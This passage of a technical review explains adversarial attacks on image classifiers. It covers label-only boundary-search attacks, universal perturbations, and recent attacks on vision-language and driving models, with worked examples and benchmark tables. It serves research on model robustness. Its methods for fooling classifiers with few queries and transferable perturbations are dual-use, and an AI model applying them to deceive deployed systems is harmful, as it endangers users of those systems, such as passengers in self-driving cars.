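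Clipping keeps every pixel between 0 and 255 throughout. The test in steps 3 and 4 can use any yes-or-no criterion, not just a wrong label, as long as the attacker can find a starting point that meets it. For example, the criterion could be that the right class drops out of the model's top five guesses, or that a speech recogniser gets a certain share of the words wrong.

In the toy classifier, the attack could start from (0.2, 0.5), which has a margin of −0.1 and is therefore labelled B. This point is 0.3 away from the original image at (0.5, 0.5). On the straight line between them, only the first pixel changes, and the label switches back to A at (0.25, 0.5). An attack that only moved straight towards the original would stop there, at a distance of 0.25, although the nearest boundary point is 0.224 away in another direction.

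With two pixels the sphere is a circle, so a sideways step can go in only two directions. One leads to (0.26, 0.57), where the margin is 0.09 and the label is A, so the attack discards the step. The other leads to (0.26, 0.43), where the margin is −0.05 and the label is still B. The candidate's distance from the original has not changed, but the line between them crosses the boundary at a distance of 0.227 from the original, so the candidate can now move closer. Repeating these moves with smaller and smaller steps brings the candidate towards (0.3, 0.4), at a distance of 0.224.

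### How the step sizes adapt

One of the two sideways steps succeeded, and in higher dimensions about half should. If the boundary near the candidate is flat, a random step that crosses it has a mirror image that does not, and Gaussian noise makes the two equally likely. The attacker can therefore use the success rate to judge whether $\delta$ is small enough for the boundary to look flat. The attack reduces $\delta$ if far fewer than half of the sideways steps keep the wrong label, and increases it if about half or more do. It adjusts $\epsilon$ in the same way, using the share of inward steps that succeed.

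The mirror-image argument no longer holds at the nearest boundary point. The circle around the toy image touches the boundary at (0.3, 0.4) and curves back into A on both sides, so every sideways step from this point fails. From a candidate slightly further out, only small steps can succeed. Both step sizes therefore shrink towards the end, and the attack has converged when $\epsilon$ approaches zero. On a real network, the result may be a local minimum. Ten runs on the same photograph ended in two different perturbations of about the same size.

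### The 2017 results

Brendel and colleagues scored each attack by the squared L2 distance divided by the number of values in the image. They took the median over 1,000 images for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 250 for ImageNet. Because the distance is squared, a score four times as high means a perturbation twice as long. The table gives the untargeted results, with the ImageNet networks in the last three columns.

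| Attack | MNIST (× 10⁻³) | CIFAR-10 (× 10⁻⁶) | VGG-19 (× 10⁻⁷) | ResNet-50 (× 10⁻⁷) | Inception v3 (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 9.7 |
| DeepFool | 4.3 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 2.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| Boundary attack | 3.6 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

Using only labels, the boundary attack found smaller perturbations than the Carlini and Wagner attack on every network except the one for MNIST. DeepFool beat both on ImageNet, which is surprising because the Carlini and Wagner attack had clearly beaten DeepFool there in Carlini and Wagner's own tests. Here the Carlini and Wagner attack ran with its default settings and probably could have done better. In the targeted tests, it found smaller perturbations than the boundary attack on all three networks tried: 4.8 against 6.5 on MNIST, 30 against 33 on CIFAR-10 and 57 against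 99 on VGG-19, in the units of the table.

The pixel values behind these scores evidently run from 0 to 1, since on that scale the Carlini and Wagner attack's MNIST score corresponds to an L2 distance of 1.31, close to the 1.36 that its inventors reported. The boundary attack's score on ResNet-50 then corresponds to a typical change of 0.0003 per value, less than a tenth of the step between neighbouring levels in an 8-bit image. An attacker who has to submit ordinary image files therefore needs a larger perturbation that survives rounding.

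The boundary attack needs many more queries because it works without gradients. On ResNet-50, averaged over 20 images, DeepFool needed about 7 forward and 37 backward passes, the Carlini and Wagner attack needed 16,000 of each, and the boundary attack needed 1.2 million forward passes. Most of these 1.2 million passes go into the last refinements. In one targeted example, a picture that started as a Dalmatian looked clearly like a tiger cat after about 10,000 queries, with no trace of the dog, but the network still labelled it a Dalmatian.

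Defensive distillation, which hides gradients, did not stop the boundary attack. FGSM failed completely on the distilled networks, while the boundary attack's score rose only from 3.6 to 4.2 on MNIST and from 5.6 to 13 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 perturbation was still tiny, but it was about 50 percent longer than without distillation, a bigger difference than Brendel and colleagues' phrase "fairly similar" suggests. The attack also worked on two commercial models from Clarifai that recognise brands and celebrities, although most of the perturbations were far larger than on the ImageNet networks and some left slightly noticeable noise.

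### Measuring the distance in each direction

A random walk learns little from a rejected move. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, replaced the walk with an optimisation over directions. For a direction $\theta$, let $g(\theta)$ be the distance from the original to the first misclassified point in that direction. The label changes in jumps, but $g$ usually changes gradually, so it has a slope that an attacker can follow. In the toy classifier, lowering the two pixels in the proportion $a$ to $b$, with $a^2 + b^2 = 1$, gives

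$$g = \frac{0.5}{2a + b}.$$

This is 0.25 when only the first pixel changes, 0.227 for (0.96, 0.28) and 0.224 for the best direction, (0.894, 0.447).

A deep network has no such formula, but the attacker can measure $g$ by moving outwards until the label changes and then narrowing down the point of change by binary search. The Opt attack, as later papers call it, measures $g$ for the current direction and for 20 random directions close to it, estimates the slope from the differences and adjusts the direction to reduce $g$. It doesn't use the model's gradient, so it also works on boosted decision trees, which have none.

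On ResNet-50, the Opt attack reached an average L2 distance of 4.71 after about 127,000 queries, while the boundary attack reached 5.98 after about 123,000. With twice as many queries, the gap narrowed, with the Opt attack at 3.11 and the boundary attack at 3.77. The Carlini and Wagner attack, which had full access to the model, reached 1.94.

### HopSkipJump

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, went back to walking along the boundary but made use of every answer, including those that the boundary attack throws away. They first released the method under the name Boundary Attack++. From a point $x$ on the boundary it queries a batch of slightly perturbed copies, 100 in the first round and more later, and computes

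$$\hat{v} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x + \delta u_b)\, u_b.$$

Each $u_b$ is a random direction of length 1, $\delta$ is now a small fixed radius, and $\phi$ is 1 if the model misclassifies the copy and −1 if it does not. Directions that lead into the misclassified region count positively and the others negatively, so the average points roughly at right angles to the boundary, as the gradient of the logit margin would. The attack steps in that direction, halving the step until the model misclassifies the result, and then returns to the boundary by binary search along the line to the original.

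In the toy classifier, a perfect estimate at (0.25, 0.5) points along (−2, −1). The first jump is as long as the current distance, 0.25, and lands near (0.03, 0.39). The line from there to the original crosses the boundary 0.230 from the original, and a second round reduces that distance to 0.226.

The next table gives median L2 distances after a fixed number of queries, all against networks of the ResNet family.

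| Test | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | Boundary | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| | Opt | 2.07 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | Boundary | 36.9 | 32.0 | 2.7 |
| | Opt | 33.6 | 13.9 | 5.3 |
| | HopSkipJump | 9.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, targeted | Boundary | 87.5 | 82.9 | 40.9 |
| | Opt | 84.4 | 71.8 | 53.8 |
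| | HopSkipJump | 72.0 | 38.8 | 11.0 |

HopSkipJump performs best in every comparison, though its lead is narrow after 1,000 queries in the targeted test on ImageNet. In that test, it had still not matched white-box attacks after 25,000 queries. Chen and colleagues think that starting from an arbitrary image of the target class may trap the search in a poor local minimum. The ImageNet medians come from only 100 images in ten classes.

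Cheng and colleagues and Chen and colleagues report conflicting figures for the boundary attack. Cheng and colleagues found an average of 5.98 on a ResNet-50 after 123,000 queries, while Chen and colleagues found a median of 2.7 after 20,000. A few hard images can raise an average above the median, and the two groups used different images, but the gap is still too large to compare query counts across papers.

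### Searching among smooth patterns

A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so a random direction is almost always a poor one. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, and image networks react strongly to patterns that vary slowly across the picture, so several attacks search only among these low-frequency patterns. The Biased Boundary Attack of 2019 replaces independent noise with Perlin noise, a cloud-like texture from computer graphics, and can also use gradients from a substitute model. QEBA restricts HopSkipJump's estimate to a smaller set of directions, such as smooth ones.

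Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, measured how much this saves on 1,000 ImageNet images. Against the network Inception-v4, HopSkipJump reached a mean L2 distance of 44.5 after 2,000 queries and 11.7 after 10,000. QEBA reached 16.5 and 3.7 after the same numbers of queries.

The paper's own attack, ARS-OPT, builds on Sign-OPT, a successor to the Opt attack. Sign-OPT checks only whether a nearby direction is better or worse than the current one, which takes a single query at the current distance in the new direction. ARS-OPT adds momentum, so each update also continues in the direction of earlier ones. Momentum did not help in the untargeted test on Inception-v4. After 10,000 queries, the distance was 9.3 with ARS-OPT and 8.8 with plain Sign-OPT. Momentum did help against a Swin Transformer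 (7.2 against 9.9) and in the targeted tests. Drawing the random directions from a grid of 56 by 56 pixels, which has 28 times fewer values than the full image, had a much larger effect on Inception-v4 and cut the distance from 9.3 to 3.9.

Gradients from other networks save even more queries at the start. With two substitute models, a variant of ARS-OPT reached 9.9 after 2,000 queries. This variant is not purely label-only, because the attacker also needs models trained for a similar task. Such models are easy to find for ImageNet but may not exist for a factory's own sensors.

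### Comparing directions without measuring them

Other attacks limit the L-infinity distance instead of L2. The best perturbations under this limit usually change every pixel by the same amount, so the attack only has to find the sign of each change. RayS (2020) starts by raising all pixels equally. It then reverses the sign of the change in large blocks of pixels, then in progressively smaller ones, and keeps each reversal that brings the boundary closer. The toy classifier has two pixels and so only four such directions. The best is to lower both pixels, which reaches the boundary at an L-infinity distance of 1/6.

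RayS uses about ten queries on a binary search each time it measures a distance. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) compares two directions without measuring either distance. The attacker tries both at the same radius, and if only one fools the model, that direction is better. If both succeed, the radius was too large, and if both fail, it was too small, so the attacker tries another. Let $a$ be the chance that a direction succeeds at the chosen radius. If the two directions are independent, the chance that exactly one succeeds is $2a(1-a)$, which reaches its maximum of one half when $a$ is one half. The best radius is therefore the median of the likely boundary distances. At that radius, a comparison should take two attempts on average, or four queries. In tests on six ImageNet networks, each round took between 3.4 and 3.9 queries on average.

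This version of ADBA fooled a ResNet-50 on 99.3 percent of images when every pixel could change by up to 5 percent of its range. It needed an average of 686 queries and a median of 273, while RayS needed an average of 1,244 and a median of 721 for a similar success rate.

### The best attacks of 2025 and 2026

RayS and ADBA both start from the same direction for every image. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, derive a starting direction from the image itself, without querying the model. Their method, DPAttack, cuts the image into small blocks and measures how much each spatial frequency (each rate at which brightness varies across a block) differs from block to block. It then draws random noise with the same mix of frequencies and keeps only the sign of each value. The boundary of a ResNet-50 lay at an average L-infinity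 distance of 0.078 in this direction, compared with 0.52 for RayS's starting direction and 0.36 for Gaussian noise. The search that follows reverses whole patches of equal sign instead of fixed-size blocks.

The following results are for 200 ImageNet images, with the same limit of 0.05 and up to 5,000 queries. TtBA, another recent attack, estimates the slope of the boundary as HopSkipJump does. The DPAttack row is for the version that chooses the block size for each image. Liu and colleagues also tested a version with a fixed block size.

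| Attack | Success within 100 queries | Within 1,000 | Within 5,000 | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 15.0% | 20.5% | 21.0% | 210 | 149 |
| TtBA | 7.5% | 32.5% | 67.5% | 1,441 | 978 |
| RayS | 25.0% | 89.5% | 100% | 522 | 263 |
| ADBA | 49.5% | 93.5% | 100% | 249 | 102 |
| DPAttack | 66.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 180 | 39 |

The averages and medians cover only successful attacks, so HopSkipJump's low figures come from the fifth of the images that it fooled. That success rate is suspiciously low. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the median L-infinity distance on an ImageNet ResNet was 0.017 after 5,000 queries, so more than half of the images were well within a limit of 0.05. Liu and colleagues report a success rate of 21 percent, and Wang and colleagues report 12.7 percent even with 10,000 queries. Different network weights or settings may explain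 the gap, but HopSkipJump probably performed worse than it can in both comparisons.

Comparing DPAttack's 180 queries with the boundary attack's 1.2 million is also unfair. The boundary attack's figure comes from running it until it can hardly shrink the perturbation any more, while DPAttack stops as soon as no pixel differs from the original by more than 0.05, or about 13 levels out of 255. Chen and colleagues measured the boundary attack's median L-infinity distance on ImageNet as 0.234 after 5,000 queries and 0.030 after 20,000, so a typical image reached DPAttack's threshold somewhere between those counts. DPAttack's median of 39 queries is still an improvement of more than a hundredfold.

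DPAttack's advantage shrinks on networks trained on adversarial examples. Within 1,000 queries, it fooled one such ImageNet network on 48.5 percent of images, compared with 45 percent for ADBA and 44.5 percent for RayS.

Targeted attacks still need many queries. Most sign patterns never reach the target class at any radius, and RayS did not succeed once on ImageNet in 5,000 queries. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) takes the signs from the difference between the original and an image of the target class. On ImageNet, about 10 percent of such directions reach the target, compared with 0.5 percent when the second image comes from another class. GuidedRay rotates, crops or recolours the target image, or adds noise to it, to get many different candidates. It tests each with one query until one works, then continues like RayS.

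| Dataset | L-infinity limit | GuidedRay, 500 queries | GuidedRay, 5,000 queries | Best older attack, 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 14.4% | 81.0% | Bounce, 69.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.03 | 2.3% | 30.4% | Bounce, 26.1% |
| ImageNet | 0.2 | 17.1% | 40.2% | HopSkipJump, 35.5% |

The ImageNet limit allows very large changes, up to a fifth of the pixel range. Under that limit, GuidedRay succeeded on 77.4 percent of the attacked images when it had 30 images of the target class instead of one. On a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples, its success rate was only 5.7 percent after 5,000 queries, and none of the older attacks exceeded 1.3 percent.

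### Queries, answers and noise

All of these attacks assume that the attacker can query the model many times. In 2019 Google's image service accepted 1,800 requests a minute, so 1.2 million queries would have taken about 11 hours, if nobody noticed the attack. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) identifies the drawback of label-only attacks as their large number of highly similar queries, often tens of thousands. A service that stores past queries can look for this pattern. The number of queries is less of a problem for the recent untargeted attacks on images. Chen and colleagues suspect that it depends on the number of input values, so attacks on time series may need even fewer queries. A Coffee series has 286 values, while a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 500 times as many.

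The search also relies on the model returning consistent labels for the same input. Brendel and colleagues expected label-only attacks to cope better with randomness in a model than gradient attacks do, but their attack never rechecks a candidate it has accepted. If labels vary near the boundary, one chance misclassification can make the attack accept a candidate that the model usually classifies correctly, and most further moves from there fail. A single wrong label can also send a binary search into the wrong half of its interval. HopSkipJump tolerates errors when estimating a direction because it averages a hundred or more labels, but it too uses binary search to return to the boundary.

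The initial noise and the clipping after each step both require a known input range, which z-normalised series lack. An attacker can avoid the noise by starting from a real series of another class, as targeted attacks already do. The clipping still requires a known range, as does the tanh substitution in the Carlini and Wagner attack.

Finally, the Gaussian step treats every value as independent of its neighbours. Brendel and colleagues were surprised that such a simple proposal worked so well on images, and expected the best choice to depend on the kind of data. People overlook small independent changes in a photograph because they look like faint grain, but on a smooth temperature curve the same changes would show up as jitter from one reading to the next. The obvious remedy is to draw smooth noise, as the low-frequency attacks do, but this saves queries only if the model reacts to slow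 changes as strongly as image networks do.

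## Universal adversarial perturbations

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single vector that the attacker computes in advance and adds to any image, without computing more gradients or querying the network again. The Carlini and Wagner attack and the boundary attack instead start a new search for every image. In 2016 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found universal perturbations for six ImageNet networks.

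### Building the vector

Let $\hat{k}(x)$ be the label that the classifier gives to image $x$. The attacker looks for one vector $v$ that satisfies two conditions:

$$\lVert v \rVert_p \le \xi \quad \text{and} \quad P\left(\hat{k}(x+v) \neq \hat{k}(x)\right) \ge 1-\delta.$$

$\xi$ is the maximum size of the vector, and $\delta$ is now the share of images that may keep their label. The probability on the left of the second condition is the fooling rate. It is based on changed labels, so an image the network misclassified from the start also counts as fooled if $v$ changes its label.

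The algorithm starts with $v = 0$ and a set of training images, and goes through the images one at a time:

1. Check whether adding $v$ already changes the image's label. If it does, go on to the next image.
2. If not, use DeepFool to find the shortest extra push that takes the perturbed image across its nearest boundary, and add this push to $v$.
3. If $v$ now exceeds the cap, project it back to size $\xi$. Under L2 this means shrinking the whole vector, and under L-infinity it means clipping each value to between $-\xi$ and $\xi$.

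After each pass, the attacker measures the fooling rate on the training images and stops once it reaches $1-\delta$. The algorithm accepts any vector within the cap and does not search for the smallest.

The toy classifier gives three class A images, (0.4, 0.4), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.6), margins of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A push of (−0.08, −0.04) moves the first image to the decision boundary and lowers all three margins by 0.2. The second image still has a margin of 0.3, so the algorithm adds (−0.12, −0.06), and $v$ becomes (−0.2, −0.1). The third image now also has a margin of 0.3, so the algorithm adds the same push again, and $v$ becomes (−0.32, −0.16). Its length is 0.36, which exceeds the L2 cap of 0.25, so the projection shrinks it to about (−0.224, −0.112).

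The final vector lowers every margin by 0.56. It fools the classifier on the first two images and leaves the third with a margin of 0.24. Each further pass adds the same step for the third image and then shrinks the result back to the same vector, so the fooling rate stays at two thirds.

### The one-class limit

The same vector lowers the margins of class B images by 0.56. Those margins are already negative, so it pushes the images further into class B. The opposite vector would fool B images and push A images further into class A. With a single straight boundary, a fixed vector can therefore fool only one of the two classes, which is half of the data if the classes are balanced. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, point out that a linear classifier with two classes still has a universal direction, because adding $v$ to the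 A images and subtracting it from the B images fools all of them if $v$ is long enough. But the attacker has to know each image's class to choose the sign.

Running the algorithm on both classes at once does not help. Suppose the training set contains one A image with a margin of 0.2 and one B image with a margin of −0.2. The push for the A image lowers both margins by 0.2. Changing the B image's label then requires raising both margins by slightly more than 0.4, which restores the A image's label. The next pass reverses this, so $v$ alternates between (−0.08, −0.04) and roughly (0.08, 0.04) and never fools both images.

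Pushes can partly cancel on deep networks too. Dai and Shu (2019), in *Fast-UAP*, observed that the shortest push for one image may point against the vector built so far and shorten it. Their version chooses the push most closely aligned with the current vector from those that fool the network on that image. It reached a given fooling rate sooner and with fewer images, and its final fooling rates were 9 percent higher on average.

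The one-class limit matters much less when a classifier has many classes. If a vector pushes every image towards the same class, it fails only on images already in that class, which is one image in a thousand with 1,000 balanced classes. Universal perturbations behave much like this on ImageNet. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues recorded which label most images of each class received after the perturbation. The classes fell into separate groups, and within each group most classes received the same label. The algorithm had not been set to target these dominant labels. The researchers suspected that the labels occupy large regions of the image space, but did not test this.

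### The 2016 results

The training set held 10,000 images, ten for each ImageNet class. The table shows the fooling rates on 50,000 other images. Pixel values range from 0 to 255.

| Network | L2 cap of 2,000 | L-infinity cap of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

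These rates are almost the same as on the training images, so the vectors generalize to new images. A vector built from only 500 training images, fewer than one per class, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30 percent of new images. Random vectors with an L2 length of 2,000 fooled CaffeNet on only 10 percent. Random noise would have to be about ten times as long to fool the network on most images.

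The researchers' figures imply that a perturbation made for one image needs a length of only about 50, so the universal vector is roughly 40 times as long, though still short compared with the image itself.

The vectors also transferred between networks. One computed on VGG-19 fooled the five other networks on 54 to 74 percent of images, and one computed on GoogLeNet fooled the other five on 39 to 46 percent. Transfer was strongest between networks with similar architectures, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19.

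Each network has many universal perturbations. Shuffling the training images produced five different vectors for GoogLeNet, and no two pointed in similar directions (the cosine of the angle between them never exceeded 0.1). This variety makes defence difficult. The researchers trained VGG-F for five more epochs (passes through the training data), adding one of ten precomputed universal perturbations to about half of the images. For each image, they scaled the perturbation to the smallest size that fooled the network. A new universal perturbation, computed for the retrained network, still fooled it on 76.2 percent of images, down from 93.7 percent before retraining. After a second round the rate was 80.0 percent, and further rounds did not improve on the first.

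### Shared directions and curved boundaries

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked to the shape of the decision boundary to explain why one vector works on thousands of unrelated photographs. The shortest perturbation for an image meets the boundary at a right angle, so its direction shows how the boundary is oriented near that image. They collected these directions for many images and found that most lay close to a small subspace, which consists of all combinations of a few basic directions. In the toy classifier, one basic direction, (2, 1), is enough.

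To test the idea, they took the subspace spanned by the 100 most important directions for CaffeNet, out of roughly 150,000 dimensions, and drew a random vector of length 2,000 from it. This vector fooled the network on nearly 38 percent of new images, compared with 10 percent for a random vector from the whole space. The subspace matters, but the experiment leaves much unexplained, because the algorithm's own vector fooled the network on about 85 percent at the same length.

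The 2017 analysis first treats the boundary near each image as flat. If every image lies at distance 1 from the boundary and all the shortest directions lie in a subspace of $m$ dimensions, then some vector no longer than

$$\frac{\sqrt{e\,m}}{\delta}$$

fools at least a share $1-\delta$ of the images, provided that the attacker may choose its sign for each image. (Here $e$ is about 2.718.) A linear classifier with $L$ classes has $m = L - 1$. For 1,000 classes and a fooling rate of 85 percent, the formula gives a length of about 350, hardly better than the 390 or so that random noise would need. CaffeNet's universal vector was only about 40 times as long as the distance to the boundary. The analysis also notes that deep networks usually have an $m$ larger than their number of classes, so a flat boundary cannot explain why universal perturbations are so small.

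The curvature of the decision boundary further explains why one perturbation can work on many images. If a class fills a disc of radius 5 and an image lies 1 inside the edge, the shortest way out has length 1. A step at right angles to that path, in either direction, leaves the disc after a distance of 3, whereas it would never cross a flat boundary. If the boundary bends around many images in the same direction, one vector along that direction can push them all out, whatever its sign. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved that small universal perturbations exist under this condition, and that stronger curvature makes them smaller.

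They then looked for such directions in LeNet, trained on CIFAR-10. They used the average curvature of the boundary near 100 images to identify a subspace in which the boundary bends around most images. Random vectors from that subspace fooled nearly 85 percent of new images. The 2016 algorithm needed at least 2,000 training images to fool about as many. Random vectors of the same length from the subspace of shortest directions did much worse. These results strongly support the explanation for LeNet, though it is much smaller than the networks used on ImageNet. A subspace full of effective vectors also explains why retraining against ten of them helped so little. A second network had some of the same curved directions, which would explain why perturbations transfer between networks.

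Curvature helps an attacker less when there are only two classes. Where the boundary bends around class A, it bends away from class B, so a direction that easily moves A images across the boundary works poorly for B images at the same place.

### Perturbations as features

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, later explained universal perturbations in terms of what the network recognises. They followed directions along which the decision boundary curves strongly and found that each is associated with a class. Adding enough of one direction to almost any CIFAR-10 image made a network label it "frog". In one example, faint diamond-shaped stripes changed the label of a deer to "frog". Along other directions, where the boundary bends the opposite way, the same kind of change made the network label frogs as something else. The network's score for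 a class was roughly the sum of one part that depended on the chosen direction and another that depended on the rest of the image, so the stripes had much the same effect on a deer as on a ship. The network also uses these directions to classify ordinary images, and suppressing them reduces its accuracy.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, described the photograph as noise and the universal perturbation as the signal. They computed the logits of an image alone, of a perturbation alone and of the two added together, and measured how strongly these correlate. With ordinary random noise, the logits of the sum resembled those of the image (a correlation of 0.91 at one noise level). With a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion", they resembled those of the perturbation, and their correlation with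 the image's logits was close to zero. A perturbation made for a single image carried little signal on its own.

The main demonstration is weak evidence because it uses one photograph and one target class, but a second experiment is more convincing. If photographs are only background noise, an attacker should be able to build the perturbation from unrelated pictures. For GoogLeNet, perturbations built from ImageNet's training images sent 59.9 percent of test images to the target class, averaged over eight targets. Perturbations built from three other photo collections, one of them of scenes, sent between 58.9 and 60.0 percent. Plain white images and random noise worked less well, so the background has to resemble a photograph to some extent.

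With the contrast increased, the sea lion perturbations show shapes that look a little like sea lions. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) tested whether the network responds to such shapes in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*. They cut 80-by-80-pixel patches out of universal perturbations for ten broad ImageNet classes. The patches that fooled the network most often were also the ones in which a person could best recognise the class. Universal perturbations kept part of their effect when shifted across the image, while perturbations made for single images fell to chance level after a shift of more than eight pixels.

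Park and colleagues found that universal perturbations contain only part of what a network knows about a class. They added a perturbation for a random target class to each training image, relabelled the image as that class, and trained a new network on the result. The perturbation was then the only useful clue to the label. When each image had its own perturbation, the new network classified 74.5 percent of ordinary test images correctly. With universal perturbations, it classified 23.2 percent correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Accuracy fell as more images shared each perturbation, from 57.4 percent with eight images to 34.3 percent with sixteen and 21.8 percent with thirty-two. A perturbation that has to work on every image apparently keeps a few prominent patterns and loses most of the subtle ones.

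The geometric and feature accounts are compatible, since a direction along which the boundary bends around most images can also be a pattern that the network associates with a class. Neither account predicts that targeted perturbations will transfer reliably between networks. Zhang and colleagues' sea lion perturbation for VGG-19 changed the labels of 35 percent of images on ResNet-152, but that network labeled only 0.01 percent as sea lions. The closely related VGG-16 labeled 45 percent as sea lions.

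### Stronger, data-free and class-specific versions

The 2016 algorithm is slow because it runs DeepFool on one image at a time. Zhang and colleagues instead used ordinary network training, but updated only the perturbation $v$. Each step averages the gradient of a loss over 32 images, updates $v$ with the optimiser Adam and rescales $v$ to the cap. A thousand steps are enough. The loss is a version of Carlini and Wagner's logit margin, limited so that images $v$ already fools do not dominate the average.

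*A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) compares published fooling rates at the usual L-infinity cap of 10. The table shows some of them.

| Method | Images used | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm (2016) | ImageNet | 78.3% | 77.8% | 84.0% |
| NAG (2018) | ImageNet | 77.6% | 83.8% | 87.2% |
| DF-UAP (2020) | ImageNet | 94.3% | 95.0% | 90.1% |
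| Cos-UAP (2021) | ImageNet | 97.4% | 96.4% | 90.2% |
| GD-UAP (2018) | None | 63.1% | 64.7% | 37.3% |
| AAA (2018) | Synthetic | 71.6% | 72.8% | 60.7% |
| DF-UAP (2020) | Other photographs | 92.2% | 91.6% | 79.9% |
| Cos-UAP (2021) | Artificial jigsaw patterns | 89.5% | 86.8% | 65.4% |

DF-UAP is the training method just described. The group that wrote the survey also invented DF-UAP and Cos-UAP, and the figures come from different papers, so small differences mean little. But the gain of more than 15 points over the original algorithm on the VGG networks is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

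NAG, a generative method, trains a second network to turn random numbers into perturbations. One part of the loss favors perturbations that fool the classifier, and another keeps them different from each other, so the network produces many universal perturbations instead of one. Some other generators also take the image as input, so their perturbations vary with the image and are not universal, even though the same generator is used for all images. According to *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023), such a generator changes flat areas differently from textured ones.

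Data-free methods suit an attacker who has the network but not its training images. GD-UAP searches for a vector that makes the neurons in every layer respond as strongly as possible, which disturbs the features that later layers rely on. AAA creates substitute images by altering noise until the network confidently assigns it to a class, then trains a generator on these images. DUAttack builds a striped perturbation using only predicted labels, so it doesn't need the network's weights.

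The survey's figures include clear exceptions to its rule of thumb that perturbations transfer better to other networks when they more often fool the network they were computed on. The original VGG-19 perturbation fooled VGG-19 on 78 percent of images and ResNet-152 on 58 percent. T-UAP, designed for better transfer, fooled VGG-19 on 94 percent but ResNet-152 on only 36 percent.

An attacker may also want to fool some classes and spare the rest, since a classifier that suddenly fails on everything attracts attention. In the toy classifier, a vector built from A images leaves every B label unchanged, but in deep networks the damage spreads to other classes. In *CD-UAP*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) built a perturbation from five of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, and accuracy fell by 63 percentage points on those five and by 54 points on the other 95. When they drew half of each training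 batch from the other classes and added a separate loss to preserve their labels, the drops became 49 and 17 points. On ImageNet, with a higher cap of 15, a perturbation aimed at aircraft lowered ResNet-152's accuracy by 79 points on aircraft and 16 points on everything else.

Defences have improved since the retraining experiment of 2016. According to the survey, retraining was weak because it used a fixed set of perturbations, which taught the network to resist those and few others. Universal adversarial training updates the perturbation and the network together, so the network always trains against an up-to-date perturbation. A later version keeps a separate perturbation for each class, which makes the network considerably more robust.

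### Image-text models and driving systems

In 2025 and 2026 much of the research moved from classifiers to models that connect images with language. CLIP, for example, converts images and captions into vectors and places matching pairs close together. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) presents universal perturbations against CLIP models. These perturbations transfer across datasets, kinds of image, models and tasks. The attacker computes them on substitute models and does not need to query the target.

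*Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) attacks both the image and text inputs of a vision-language model, so that it matches images with the wrong texts. It adds an ordinary universal perturbation to the images. Words are discrete, so it can't add small numbers to them and instead replaces a word in each text with the same fixed word. *LAMP* (2026) attacks models that answer questions about several images at once, such as which of two places is more developed. Its universal perturbations succeeded about 70 percent of the time against each of two defences, while an earlier method reached 56 percent against one of them.

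Success is harder to define when a model answers in free text. *VisInject* (2026) therefore scores separately whether the perturbation disrupted the answer and whether it injected the content the attacker wanted. A single success rate would hide this distinction, which resembles the one between untargeted and targeted attacks. The test covers 6,615 pairs of responses, made with 21 universal images and 147 altered photographs.

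The strongest recent evidence against easy transfer comes from self-driving. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) noted in April that nobody had yet tried universal attacks on driving systems built on image-text models. It also explained that transfer matters there because an attacker who sticks a patch on roadside infrastructure may not know which model a passing car uses. In June, *Off the Rails* (2026) tested transfer between four driving planners, models that turn camera images into a path for the car. The researchers computed one perturbation for each planner, added it to every frame of a camera and tried it on the other three. Transfer was close to zero between different designs and partial within one family. The 2016 networks were all ImageNet classifiers with the same 1,000 labels, while these planners differ in design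 and in how they crop and combine camera images, so the earlier transfer rates are weak evidence about transfer between planners.

### Fixed shapes and shared directions

The same vector can be added to every input only if all inputs have the same shape. Image networks usually resize and crop photographs to a standard shape before classifying them. Sentences vary in length, so one group, described in a survey by Zhang and colleagues, added the same small vector to the numerical representation of every word. The full perturbation therefore grows with the sentence. Time series of variable length would need a similar rule.

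Even when all inputs have the same length, the vector must also line up with the relevant parts of each one. An image network can respond to a sea lion pattern in many positions, and the shift test by Park and colleagues confirms that exact position matters less for universal perturbations than for individual ones. This tolerance may not extend to a model that relies on a particular peak at a particular time step.

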